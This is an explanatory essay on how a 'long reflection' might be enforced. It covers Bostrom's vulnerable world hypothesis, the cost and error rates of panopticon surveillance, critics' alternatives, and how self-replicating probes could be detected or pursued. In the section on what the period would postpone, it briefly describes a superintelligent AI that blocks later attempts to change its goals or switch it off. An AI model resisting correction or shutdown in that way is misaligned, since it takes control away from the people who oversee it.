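# Enforcing a reflection period: surveillance demands and privacy-preserving alternatives

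## What a reflection period would forbid and how a violation could be seen

A reflection period is a stretch of time in which humanity works out what it values and avoids irreversible steps, meaning those that later generations could not undo, or could undo only with enormous difficulty. The philosophers who proposed it usually call it the long reflection. They point out that people in earlier ages held moral beliefs that later ages found appalling, and that it would be surprising if the present were the first exception. A civilisation that settled other star systems now could carry its errors along for billions of years, so on this view it should think first. Someone would have to notice if a person, a company or a government took an irreversible step anyway, and how closely they must watch depends a good deal on what the step physically involves.

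### How long it might last

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, described the idea in a January 2018 interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The period would begin once humanity had cut the risk of extinction to basically zero and had far more technological power and empirical knowledge than it has today. Humanity would then spend tens of thousands of years without moving to the stars or committing itself to one form of civilisation. He pictured perhaps 10 billion people debating what has value for 10,000 years, which is very little for a species that might last billions. The length was not fixed even then, as Wiblin and Harris's introduction to the interview gives it as "hundreds or thousands of years".

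Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, adopted the idea and MacAskill's name for it in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His strategy for humanity, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*, has three phases: reaching existential security, the Long Reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, is low and stays low. Ord calculates that at a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started there and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

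Later estimates are much shorter. In August 2022 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation behind both interviews, that AI might speed up ethical reflection enough for the whole process to take about a decade of calendar time. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that draws on work at the research group Forethought, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. According to the same essay, Ord has said that he did not intend the Long Reflection as an exact plan.

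A reflection period of ten millennia is much harder to enforce than one of a decade. Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that someone succeeds in committing a forbidden act, and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one success in *T* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 1 per cent over ten years and more than 99.99 per cent over 10,000. To keep the chance at 1 per cent over the longer period, *p* would have to fall to about one in a million. The longer period therefore requires either a system a thousand times more reliable or one that keeps improving, as in Ord's example of falling risk.

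### What it would postpone

The clearest case is the launch of self-replicating probes. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a survey of the field, describes small, extremely fast craft that would carry a blueprint, build a settlement where they arrive and then make more craft. A brief burst of launches could settle a significant fraction of the reachable universe. This would be hard to undo because pursuers who set out later might never catch up, and the settlements would keep multiplying. The survey mentions a partial remedy, agreements that uncrewed missions must be able to respond to messages from Earth, but someone who meant to break the rules would presumably leave that feature out.

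Another candidate is the release of a superintelligent AI that nobody can correct. A system far more capable than people could block every later attempt to change its goals or switch it off. Engineered pathogens that could cause mass casualties belong on the list because they spread beyond the control of whoever released them, and the deaths are permanent. Irreversible changes to minds are more speculative. A person who re-engineers their own motives might lose the wish to change back, and if enough people did this, the reflection would be left to beings who no longer cared about its question. The list could also include powerful radio messages to possible alien civilisations, since nobody can recall a signal. 80,000 Hours thinks some more collective thinking would be wise before anyone sends them.

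Hardly anyone wants to cause a plague, but space settlement appeals to many people, and altering their own minds might too. In Ord's ordering, humanity would have brought the dangers from pathogens and AI under control before the reflection began, so it would only have to maintain those safeguards. A ban on interstellar settlement would be a new demand, and many of the people it restricted would have no ill intent.

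### Why one defector can be enough

A defector is a person, group or state that takes a forbidden irreversible step while others hold back. Some defectors would be malicious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Others would have ordinary motives. They might want the resources of other star systems before their rivals get them, feel certain that their values need no revision, or fear that a competing state is about to go first. Penalties might deter many of these people, but would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

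Whether a single successful violation defeats the delay depends on how far its effects spread. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they can build only one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities might well escape destruction. If they can instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Self-replicating probes and uncorrectable AI resemble the biological agent because their effects keep growing without further help from whoever started them. One company that launched such probes would therefore defeat the delay, even if every other company observed it.

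For the same reason, Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk from technologies that make it easy by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one such person devastate civilisation or would require thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the residual shifts it by only about a third of one order, out of several.

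The same reasoning applies to governments. Bostrom argues that if a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery to prevent its misuse. He adds that a state might cite a constitutional right to privacy, among other reasons, for lacking that machinery, and that other states might reject this justification.

The reflection period is meant to keep humanity's options open, but a ban that one defector can defeat seems to require an authority able to see and stop defectors everywhere. That authority could itself close options permanently. Bostrom acknowledges that despotic regimes could use stronger surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government with a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. People who believe that everything they do is recorded may also become more guarded,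 which is a problem for a reflection period because it consists largely of open argument.

Bostrom's case for such powers extends only to the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority of the population very strongly disapproves of. Releasing a plague easily meets that test, but it is much less clear that settling another star system or altering one's own mind would.

### Five properties that decide how much watching a ban needs

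The dilemma is worse for some acts than for others. To assess whether surveillance could feasibly stop a dangerous technology, Bostrom asks how long it takes to use destructively, how observable the actions are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. His discussion of scarce inputs and tolerable misses elsewhere in the paper adds two more properties to consider, making five in all.

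The *footprint* of an activity is the set of physical traces it leaves, such as heat, power use, rare materials or large buildings. An observer can detect an activity with a large footprint from outside the site or from orbit, but if the whole activity fits in a kitchen, a person or device has to monitor the inside of that kitchen.

A *chokepoint* is an input or machine that the forbidden act needs and that few suppliers can provide. Where one exists, the authorities can watch the suppliers and leave nearly everyone else alone. Bostrom gives the example of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. A small number of closely monitored firms could offer it as a service, so that not just anybody could buy a machine. He points out that such restrictions fail when the ingredients are already available everywhere or when too many parts of the economy need them.

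How often inspectors need to visit depends on the time between preparation and completion. Suppose a yearly visit has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a secret project. If the project takes ten years and the visits are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or just under 3 per cent. Mediocre inspection is therefore good enough for slow projects. An act that takes an afternoon requires continuous watching and someone close enough to intervene.

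The harder a forbidden act is to distinguish from innocent ones, the more closely observers must watch. Little else looks like a launch towards another star. But a laboratory studying a virus to make a vaccine may look much like one studying it to make a weapon, and then the observer has to find out what the work is for. Evidence of purpose is found in documents and conversations, so a ban on an act with many innocent lookalikes tends to become intrusive even when the act is easy to see.

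The last property is whether anyone can still *reverse a missed case*. Bostrom concludes that even a hypothetical global warming far worse than the real one would not require pre-emptive surveillance of individuals, because dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. Spot checks and fines may be enough for acts of that kind, but they are useless against a probe that nothing can overtake.

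### An enrichment plant and a bomb made of glass

Two nuclear cases, one real and one imaginary, are near opposite ends of this scale. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, physics is different. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way will make a nuclear explosion.

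Bostrom then follows the attempts to contain the discovery. Szilard tries secrecy, but he can persuade few colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea. A government ban on nuclear physics would mean closing university departments without a public explanation. The unemployed physicists would speculate about the secret, and some would guess it. The next option is to confiscate the materials. A society can hardly give up metal. It could stop making glass and seize existing panes, but fragments would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. The remaining option is surveillance. Bostrom describes networks of paid informants, frequent police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring, with punishments as harsh as execution on the spot. He calls this the optimistic scenario. He also finds it plausible that the undeterrable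 residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

| Property | Uranium enrichment plant | Bomb of glass, metal and a battery |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | An industrial site with a substantial power supply | A tabletop |
| Chokepoint | Specialised equipment and the uranium itself | None, since the parts are in almost every building |
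| Time to completion | Usually years | Possibly an afternoon |
| Innocent lookalikes | Some: similar plants make reactor fuel | Countless everyday uses of the same objects |
| After a miss | Others may still have time to stop the programme before it yields a weapon | A city is gone, and hundreds of such cases would devastate civilisation |

A picture of an enrichment plant does not show whether it is for weapons, because a similar plant can supply a power station, so someone may have to go in and measure. Still, inspectors have a physical site and its material to examine, and the record under these conditions is fairly good. Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima and knows of no non-state group believed to have had one. He partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts, and the difficulty of the physics must account for much of the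 rest.

That difficulty can change. Bostrom says people should discourage research on laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to enrich uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes proliferation easier. Every act on the list may likewise leave a smaller footprint in the future than it does today, and a reflection period that permits rapid scientific progress would probably shrink some of these footprints.

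### General surveillance and activity monitoring

The two nuclear cases call for different kinds of monitoring. General surveillance continuously monitors whole populations, whatever they are doing. Its extreme form is Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Activity monitoring covers only a specific material, machine, site or kind of action. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns about uranium and something about the staff, but reliably preventing the glass bomb would require monitoring what everyone was doing with their hands, because any table might hold one.

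The boundary is not sharp. The targeted measures that Bostrom suggests against biological risks include background checks and the monitoring of personnel in some types of laboratory. This still counts as activity monitoring, though it covers only people who have chosen a particular job, and only because that job gives them access to something dangerous. The group being monitored can also grow, since a licence requirement for amateur biologists, which he also suggests, covers more people than a check on the staff of a few high-security laboratories.

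Bostrom thinks targeted measures offer partial protection against a limited set of dangers. He argues that a general ability to survive any invention that lets individuals cause mass destruction would require ubiquitous real-time surveillance of the whole world. That claim rests largely on inventions nobody has foreseen. The enforcers of a reflection period would start with a list of acts people have already identified, and could look for a footprint or a chokepoint for each. But research would presumably continue throughout the period, whether it lasted ten years or 10,000, and might produce something with the properties of the glass bomb that monitors built around the original list were not designed to detect.

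## Universal surveillance, its cost and its errors

The case for universal surveillance starts from the fact that nobody can predict everything research might produce. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way to uninvent a technology.

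### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom claims that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

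Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and identifies three features of it. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are involved. Third, human motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue their own interests, and a few people belong to the apocalyptic residual.

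This definition fits a reflection period imperfectly. A fleet of self-replicating probes might kill nobody, and then it would not devastate civilisation in Bostrom's sense. He mentions a variant of the hypothesis that covers existential catastrophe, including the permanent blighting of humanity's potential, and a badly judged settlement of the stars could count as that. But he deliberately bases his argument on more ordinary disasters. He says that even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. They might not accept it to stop a space launch.

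### Which dangers call for watching individuals

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, and only one of them depends centrally on watching individuals.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to | Preventive policing everywhere |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors gain by using destructive means | Effective global governance |
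| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many actors gain by each doing slight damage | Regulation that every state enforces |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A hidden risk turns an apparently sensible project into a disaster | More caution before going ahead |

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, nuclear deterrence is unstable because missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect, so whichever side attacks first survives relatively unharmed. Better surveillance of citizens would do little to prevent such an attack, because governments would be the ones launching it. Bostrom thinks surveillance could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

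"Surprising strangelets" is a scenario in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but experts have miscalculated before. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

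Type-2b cases rarely need constant watching, though Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an invention that made organised crime far easier to expand.

A reflection period would forbid acts of more than one type. Engineering a pathogen that a small group could make would be Type-1. Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real example of Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Interstellar settlement is probably also Type-2a as long as only governments and large companies can attempt it. Surveillance of citizens would do little to prevent a launch ordered by the government that ran the surveillance.

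### Why secrecy, scarcity and punishment are not enough

Before turning to surveillance, Bostrom considers gentler responses, such as giving up dangerous technology. He thinks it sensible to abandon particular lines of research and to speed up protective inventions relative to harmful ones. But stopping all technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe.

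Secrecy fails partly because a single leak is enough. If 100 laboratories know a dangerous fact and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is about 95 per cent. Bostrom and two co-authors call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger tends to decide for everybody. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The article's writer argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. Bostrom admits that the public record is biased, since a successful suppression might leave no trace. Even perfect secrecy would not stop another scientist from making the discovery independently.

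Restricting materials and punishing offenders will not always work either. In the glass bomb example, the parts were available everywhere and no penalty would deter the apocalyptic residual. Screening can help for a while if a new technology at first requires specialised skill and equipment, because employers can check everyone who works in the relevant laboratories. Once the technique becomes easy, the whole population would need to be screened.

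That leaves surveillance combined with the ability to intervene. Bostrom argues that states would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction.

### How the panopticon would work

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" vignette, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of how such a system could be used. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces and motor vehicles, so removing it gives them no privacy.

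The tag continuously sends encrypted video and audio to remote computers. The encryption would keep outsiders from intercepting the stream, but in this design it would not protect the wearer from the operator, whose machines have to interpret the contents. People could not protect themselves by encrypting their own messages either, because the cameras would record what they typed and what appeared on their screens.

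AI software then classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed around the clock, where an officer watches the video and listens to the sound. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the wearer is arrested or otherwise penalized.

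In the vignette, software protects privacy by blurring intimate parts of the body. The system can also remove faces and name tags, and release them only when an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. These measures limit what an officer sees of a person's body and identity, but not what the system records of their conversations. Even without a face or name tag, someone's home, voice and daily route would often be enough to identify them.

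An attack prepared in an afternoon might be carried out before the officer can ask questions or the inspector can visit. Bostrom still finds it plausible that a state making full use of 2019 technology could have stabilised a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

### A requirement rather than a recommendation

Bostrom's vignette describes what a general defence against black balls would require, but it is easy to read as a proposal. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an April 2019 report in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, presents him as arguing in favour of mass surveillance. The occasion was a talk that month, *How civilization could destroy itself* (Bostrom, 2019), in which he discussed the same ideas with Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED. Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance",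 and he conceded that surveillance and global governance both carried massive risks.

Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he finds them weak. He claims that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that other considerations might outweigh it.

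Still, he argues that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes many years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within hours or days. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He acknowledges that this makes oppression more likely, since whoever later gained control would have the system ready to use, but suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

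### What US$140 a year would buy

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This is a conditional claim, not an estimate of what the system would cost.

For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the system would cost roughly $1.08 trillion a year. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (a little under $90 trillion) and about 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. For 8.2 billion people, the cost rises to $1.15 trillion, which by the mid-2020s was close to 1 per cent of world GDP at market rates and clearly below 1 per cent at purchasing-power parity. Market rates are the better guide to the price of cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, while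 local wages would determine much of the cost of officers and inspectors. Bostrom has the order of magnitude right on either measure.

Countries differ widely from the average. In a country with a yearly output of $700 per person, $140 per person is a fifth of the economy. Because a Type-1 defence fails if one country stays outside it, richer states would have to pay to monitor poorer ones. This would also raise the question of who controlled the recordings.

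At $140 a year, round-the-clock monitoring comes to about 1.6 cents an hour, which has to cover the device, transmission, storage, machine interpretation and monitoring stations. The interpretation was the most speculative part in 2019 and is less so now, since general-purpose AI models can transcribe speech and describe what someone in a video is doing. Doing this for every waking minute of every person is a much larger job. Operators could save money by having a small program screen the footage and send only doubtful passages to a more capable one, but the more capable program would then never receive anything the small one failed to flag.

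Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Governments would get this saving only if they used the system against ordinary crime as well as to prevent mass destruction. They would therefore have a financial motive for *function creep*, the use of a monitoring system for purposes the public has not approved.

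### False alarms and missed attackers

The errors of universal surveillance are harder to deal with than its cost. If one person in a million cannot be deterred, which is Bostrom's figure, a population of 8.2 billion contains 8,200 would-be attackers. Suppose that over a year the surveillance system flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else.

The machine would correctly flag 8,118 attackers and wrongly flag about 8.2 million innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be right. Even an accurate machine would have this problem, because attackers are so rare that a tiny error rate among innocent people produces far more flags than there are attackers. An innocent person would have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over an 80-year life.

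A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a year is also extremely hard to achieve with continuous monitoring. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day is awake for about 350,000 minutes a year. If the software judged each minute separately and raised a false alarm only once in a million minutes, it would still produce nearly 2.9 billion false alarms a year worldwide. To get down to 8.2 million, it could make only one such mistake in about 350 million minutes. This looks hopeless for the glass bomb, because people handle glass, metal and batteries all day.

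Human review removes most of the false alarms. Suppose an officer reviewing flagged cases clears 99 per cent of innocent people but also clears 1 per cent of real attackers, and an inspector who then visits has the same error rates.

| After | Attackers still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion | Share of suspicions that are right | Attackers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
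| Machine classification | 8,118 | 8.2 million | About 1 in 1,000 | 82 |
| Officer's review | 8,037 | 82,000 | About 1 in 11 | 163 |
| Inspector's visit | 7,956 | 820 | About 9 in 10 | 244 |

Review makes the suspicions far more accurate but triples the number of missed attackers, because each stage can clear attackers as well as innocent people. The table's figures depend on the errors at each stage being independent. In practice, an attacker with a good cover story might fool both the officer and the inspector, and an innocent person with an odd hobby might alarm both.

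The labour is affordable. If an officer spends an hour on each of the 8.2 million flags and works 2,000 hours a year, about 4,100 officers could do the work. With 2.9 billion flags, the work would take more than 1.4 million officers. Much of the burden falls on the people under review, whose homes and conversations an officer examines for no good reason.

Bostrom also describes crowd review. The system would send an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the full version if at least 10 per cent of them thought it deserved investigation. If each viewer has a 5 per cent chance of being alarmed by a harmless clip, the chance that ten or more are alarmed is about 2.8 per cent, so the crowd would pass on roughly 230,000 of the 8.2 million false alarms. If each viewer has only a 15 per cent chance of being alarmed by a subtle attacker, the crowd would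 wrongly clear between 5 and 6 per cent of the attackers it saw, or around 450 people. Reviewing the false alarms would also take 820 million viewings a year and would expose some of the most awkward moments in innocent people's lives.

Whether 82 misses are tolerable depends on how far the damage from a single successful attack spreads. The whole chain from machine to inspector would have to catch more than 99.988 per cent of attackers to bring the expected number of misses below one a year. An average of one miss a year still leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. For a 99 per cent chance of a year without a miss, the system could miss no more than about one attacker in 820,000. For the same chance of a decade without a miss, with 8,200 new attempts each year, it could miss no more than one in 8.2 million.

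It would be hard to confirm that a system was this good, because real cases would be too rare to reveal its miss rate. Operators would have to stage mock attacks instead, and would need about 24,600 realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below one in 8,200. Even then, the trials would test only the methods that the testers had thought of, and a real attacker would look for others.

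The partial versions in Bostrom's notes have the same weakness. One would tag only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". Even if the list covered just 1 per cent of humanity and included 90 per cent of the attackers, 82 million people would wear tags and 820 attackers would go unwatched. A harsher policy would imprison anyone judged, from unreliable indicators, to have a greater than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the example above, a machine flag alone would not meet that standard, since it would pick out about a thousand innocent people for each attacker. The officer's review would reduce the ratio to about ten to one, so a frightened public might well accept imprisonment before any inspector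 had visited.

### Disputes about the hypothesis and the remedy

A critic can doubt that the urn contains a black ball. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He assumed something like this for most of his life but now doubts it. To explain one reason, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they had learned enough chemistry, a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but he uses the example to illustrate that a civilisation can live beside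 a simple means of destruction without suspecting it.

Nielsen also observes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would show that such devices are possible, but not that disaster had been nearly inevitable. Bostrom could reply that people must often act on unproven risks, and he claims only that the case for surveillance grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. But if reasonable estimates of that probability range from very low to very high, a government cannot use that claim to decide how much surveillance to build.

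Defenders of rapid technological progress also object that dangerous inventions may have remedies that do not require surveillance. Cheap vaccines, better masks and filtered air could blunt an engineered pandemic, and faster research might produce them sooner. Bostrom partly agrees. He considers a vulnerability closed when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, and he recommends work on disease monitoring and air filtration. But he argues that attackers may keep the advantage in some fields even after every useful technology exists. An attacker also needs to succeed in only one place, while a vaccine has to reach almost everyone in time. How often defence fails is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pathogens and bombs. These protective inventions would not stop a probe that had already left the solar system.

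Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the would-be destroyers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysics student who sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears that stronger surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which produces more would-be destroyers, who then seem to justify still more surveillance.

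If universal monitoring doubled the residual to two people in a million, a system with 99 per cent sensitivity would miss 164 attackers a year instead of 82. With no system, 8,200 would go unstopped, so the residual would have to grow more than a hundredfold before monitoring increased that number. The objection therefore has limited force when each weapon can destroy only one city. If a single use could end civilisation, 82 misses would already be a failure, and any growth in the residual would raise the sensitivity required, which was probably already out of reach. The size of the effect is unknown, since Ćirković's main illustration comes from fiction, and he calls for more research.

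Ćirković would rather identify dangerous inventions in advance. His "metatechnological map" would resemble the technology trees in strategy games, showing which inventions lead to which others so that researchers could steer away from the dangerous ones. He says a good car mechanic can tell which groups of parts are likely to fail without knowing every part. Bostrom makes a similar suggestion, that the balls in his urn might have different textures that give a clue to their colour. But Bostrom also warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information, and a published map of the easiest routes to mass destruction would help the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary.

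Nielsen doubts that any benefit would be worth life under Big Brother and suspects that there are other solutions. He still asks whether people could build "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. Some guarantees might be mathematical and others institutional. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know, although he does not offer them as models. He sees room for obvious improvements because, he says, most surveillance organisations have had little outside oversight, have seldom divided the work among bodies with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition.

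Bostrom reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point. He suggests that a surveillance system could require the consent of several independent parties before it operates, and could show each official only what they legitimately need. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both highly effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Such safeguards might make the panopticon less dangerous to live under, but they would not improve its ability to distinguish a bomb-maker from someone mending a window. Requiring several parties to agree before an officer can see a face or send a police unit would also use up some of the time left to stop an attack.

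## Detecting space launches and self-replicating probes

A rocket launch is hard to mistake for anything else, unlike the assembly of a glass bomb. So of the acts a reflection period might forbid, settling other star systems looks like the easiest to police without watching people. However, observers can detect a rocket much more easily than they can tell what it carries, and rockets from Earth may not always be the only way to leave.

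### What a self-replicating probe could do

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what a civilisation would need to send self-replicating (von Neumann) probes to every galaxy within reach. They considered only technology that seems compatible with known physics, though much of it does not exist yet.

"Eternity in Six Hours" distinguishes the replicator, the part that copies itself, from the probe, which also includes the rocket and other equipment. Its upper limit for a replicator is 500 tonnes, the mass of a 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to make one copy. Its working figure is 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms. The paper defends this figure by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh only a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Nobody knows how to build the 30-gram version. How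 easily anyone could hide a replicator depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and the two differ by a factor of nearly 17 million.

Self-replicating probes are dangerous because their numbers can double repeatedly. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and 38 doublings would turn one probe into more than 250 billion. Even with the slow 1980 design, which takes 500 years per doubling, the copying would take 19,000 years. Travel would take longer, since light needs roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

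Armstrong and Sandberg also describe how quickly a settlement could acquire the energy for further launches. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to mine the planet, and turn the material into more solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Under their assumptions, the machines would use up the planet in a little over 31 years, mining most of its mass in the last four. With six hours of sunlight, the finished collectors could power about 1.5 billion fusion-driven probes, two for each of some 760 million galaxies.

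If one probe escaped and its builders' descendants did the same at another star, pursuers who arrived a few decades later with only what they had carried would face opponents who could use the power of a star. People on Earth would not see construction at a star 100 light years away until a century after it began. The 500-tonne design would grow much more slowly and leave more time to respond.

### How much energy a fast probe needs

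The kinetic energy of a craft with mass *m* and speed *v* is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 20 per cent of light speed, γ is about 1.0206, so one gram carries 0.0206 × 0.001 × 9 × 10¹⁶, or about 1.9 trillion, joules. Around 50 American homes use that much electricity in a year, so obtaining the energy is less difficult than delivering it to a tiny object within minutes.

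Breakthrough Starshot, a research programme that the investor Yuri Milner and the physicist Stephen Hawking announced in 2016, proposed to do this by shining a ground-based laser array on a thin reflective sail. The array would have a power of about 100 gigawatts, comparable to 100 large nuclear reactors. A one-gram craft would end up with 1.9 trillion joules of kinetic energy. The array would emit that much in 19 seconds, but it would have to push the sail for minutes because most of the light's energy would not become motion. In ten minutes it would emit 60 trillion joules, about 32 times the craft's final kinetic energy.

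Someone who monitored only the electricity grid might miss the preparations. Storing those 60 trillion joules over a month would draw about 23 megawatts, or perhaps twice that after losses, which is less than many data centres use. The array would be much harder to hide, because it would be a kilometre or more across and need an enormous number of lasers.

Starshot's craft would not threaten a reflection period, since they would fly past their target and could not copy themselves. A probe sent to settle another star system would have to slow down when it arrived, so it would need to carry fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, a 30-gram replicator that uses a fission rocket to brake from 20 per cent of light speed must set out with a total mass of about 5 kilograms. A 100-gigawatt laser array would need about 26 hours to supply that craft's kinetic energy, even if none of the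 light's energy were wasted. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe weighs 35 tonnes and leaves at half the speed of light. Launching one with a system that wastes half its energy would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half.

These figures could fall if a probe braked against the magnetic field of its destination, because it would then need far less fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg leave this method out to keep their assumptions conservative.

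### Whether anyone could catch it

Suppose a defector leaves at speed *v*₁ and a pursuer follows *T* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. They meet when *v*₁(*T* + *t*) = *v*₂*t*, where *t* is the time since the pursuer left, so the chase takes *v*₁*T*/(*v*₂ − *v*₁) years. To reach a target at distance *D* first, the pursuer must leave within *D*/*v*₁ − *D*/*v*₂ years of the defector's departure. The table applies both formulas. The target is Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, about 4.25 light years away. Speeds are percentages of light speed, and the calculation ignores acceleration time.

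| Defector's speed | Pursuer's speed | Length of chase after a ten-year delay | Longest delay if the target is Proxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 months | 404 years |
| 20 | 50 | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| 50 | 80 | 17 years | 3.2 years |
| 80 | 99 | 42 years | 1 year |
| 98 | 99 | 980 years | 16 days |
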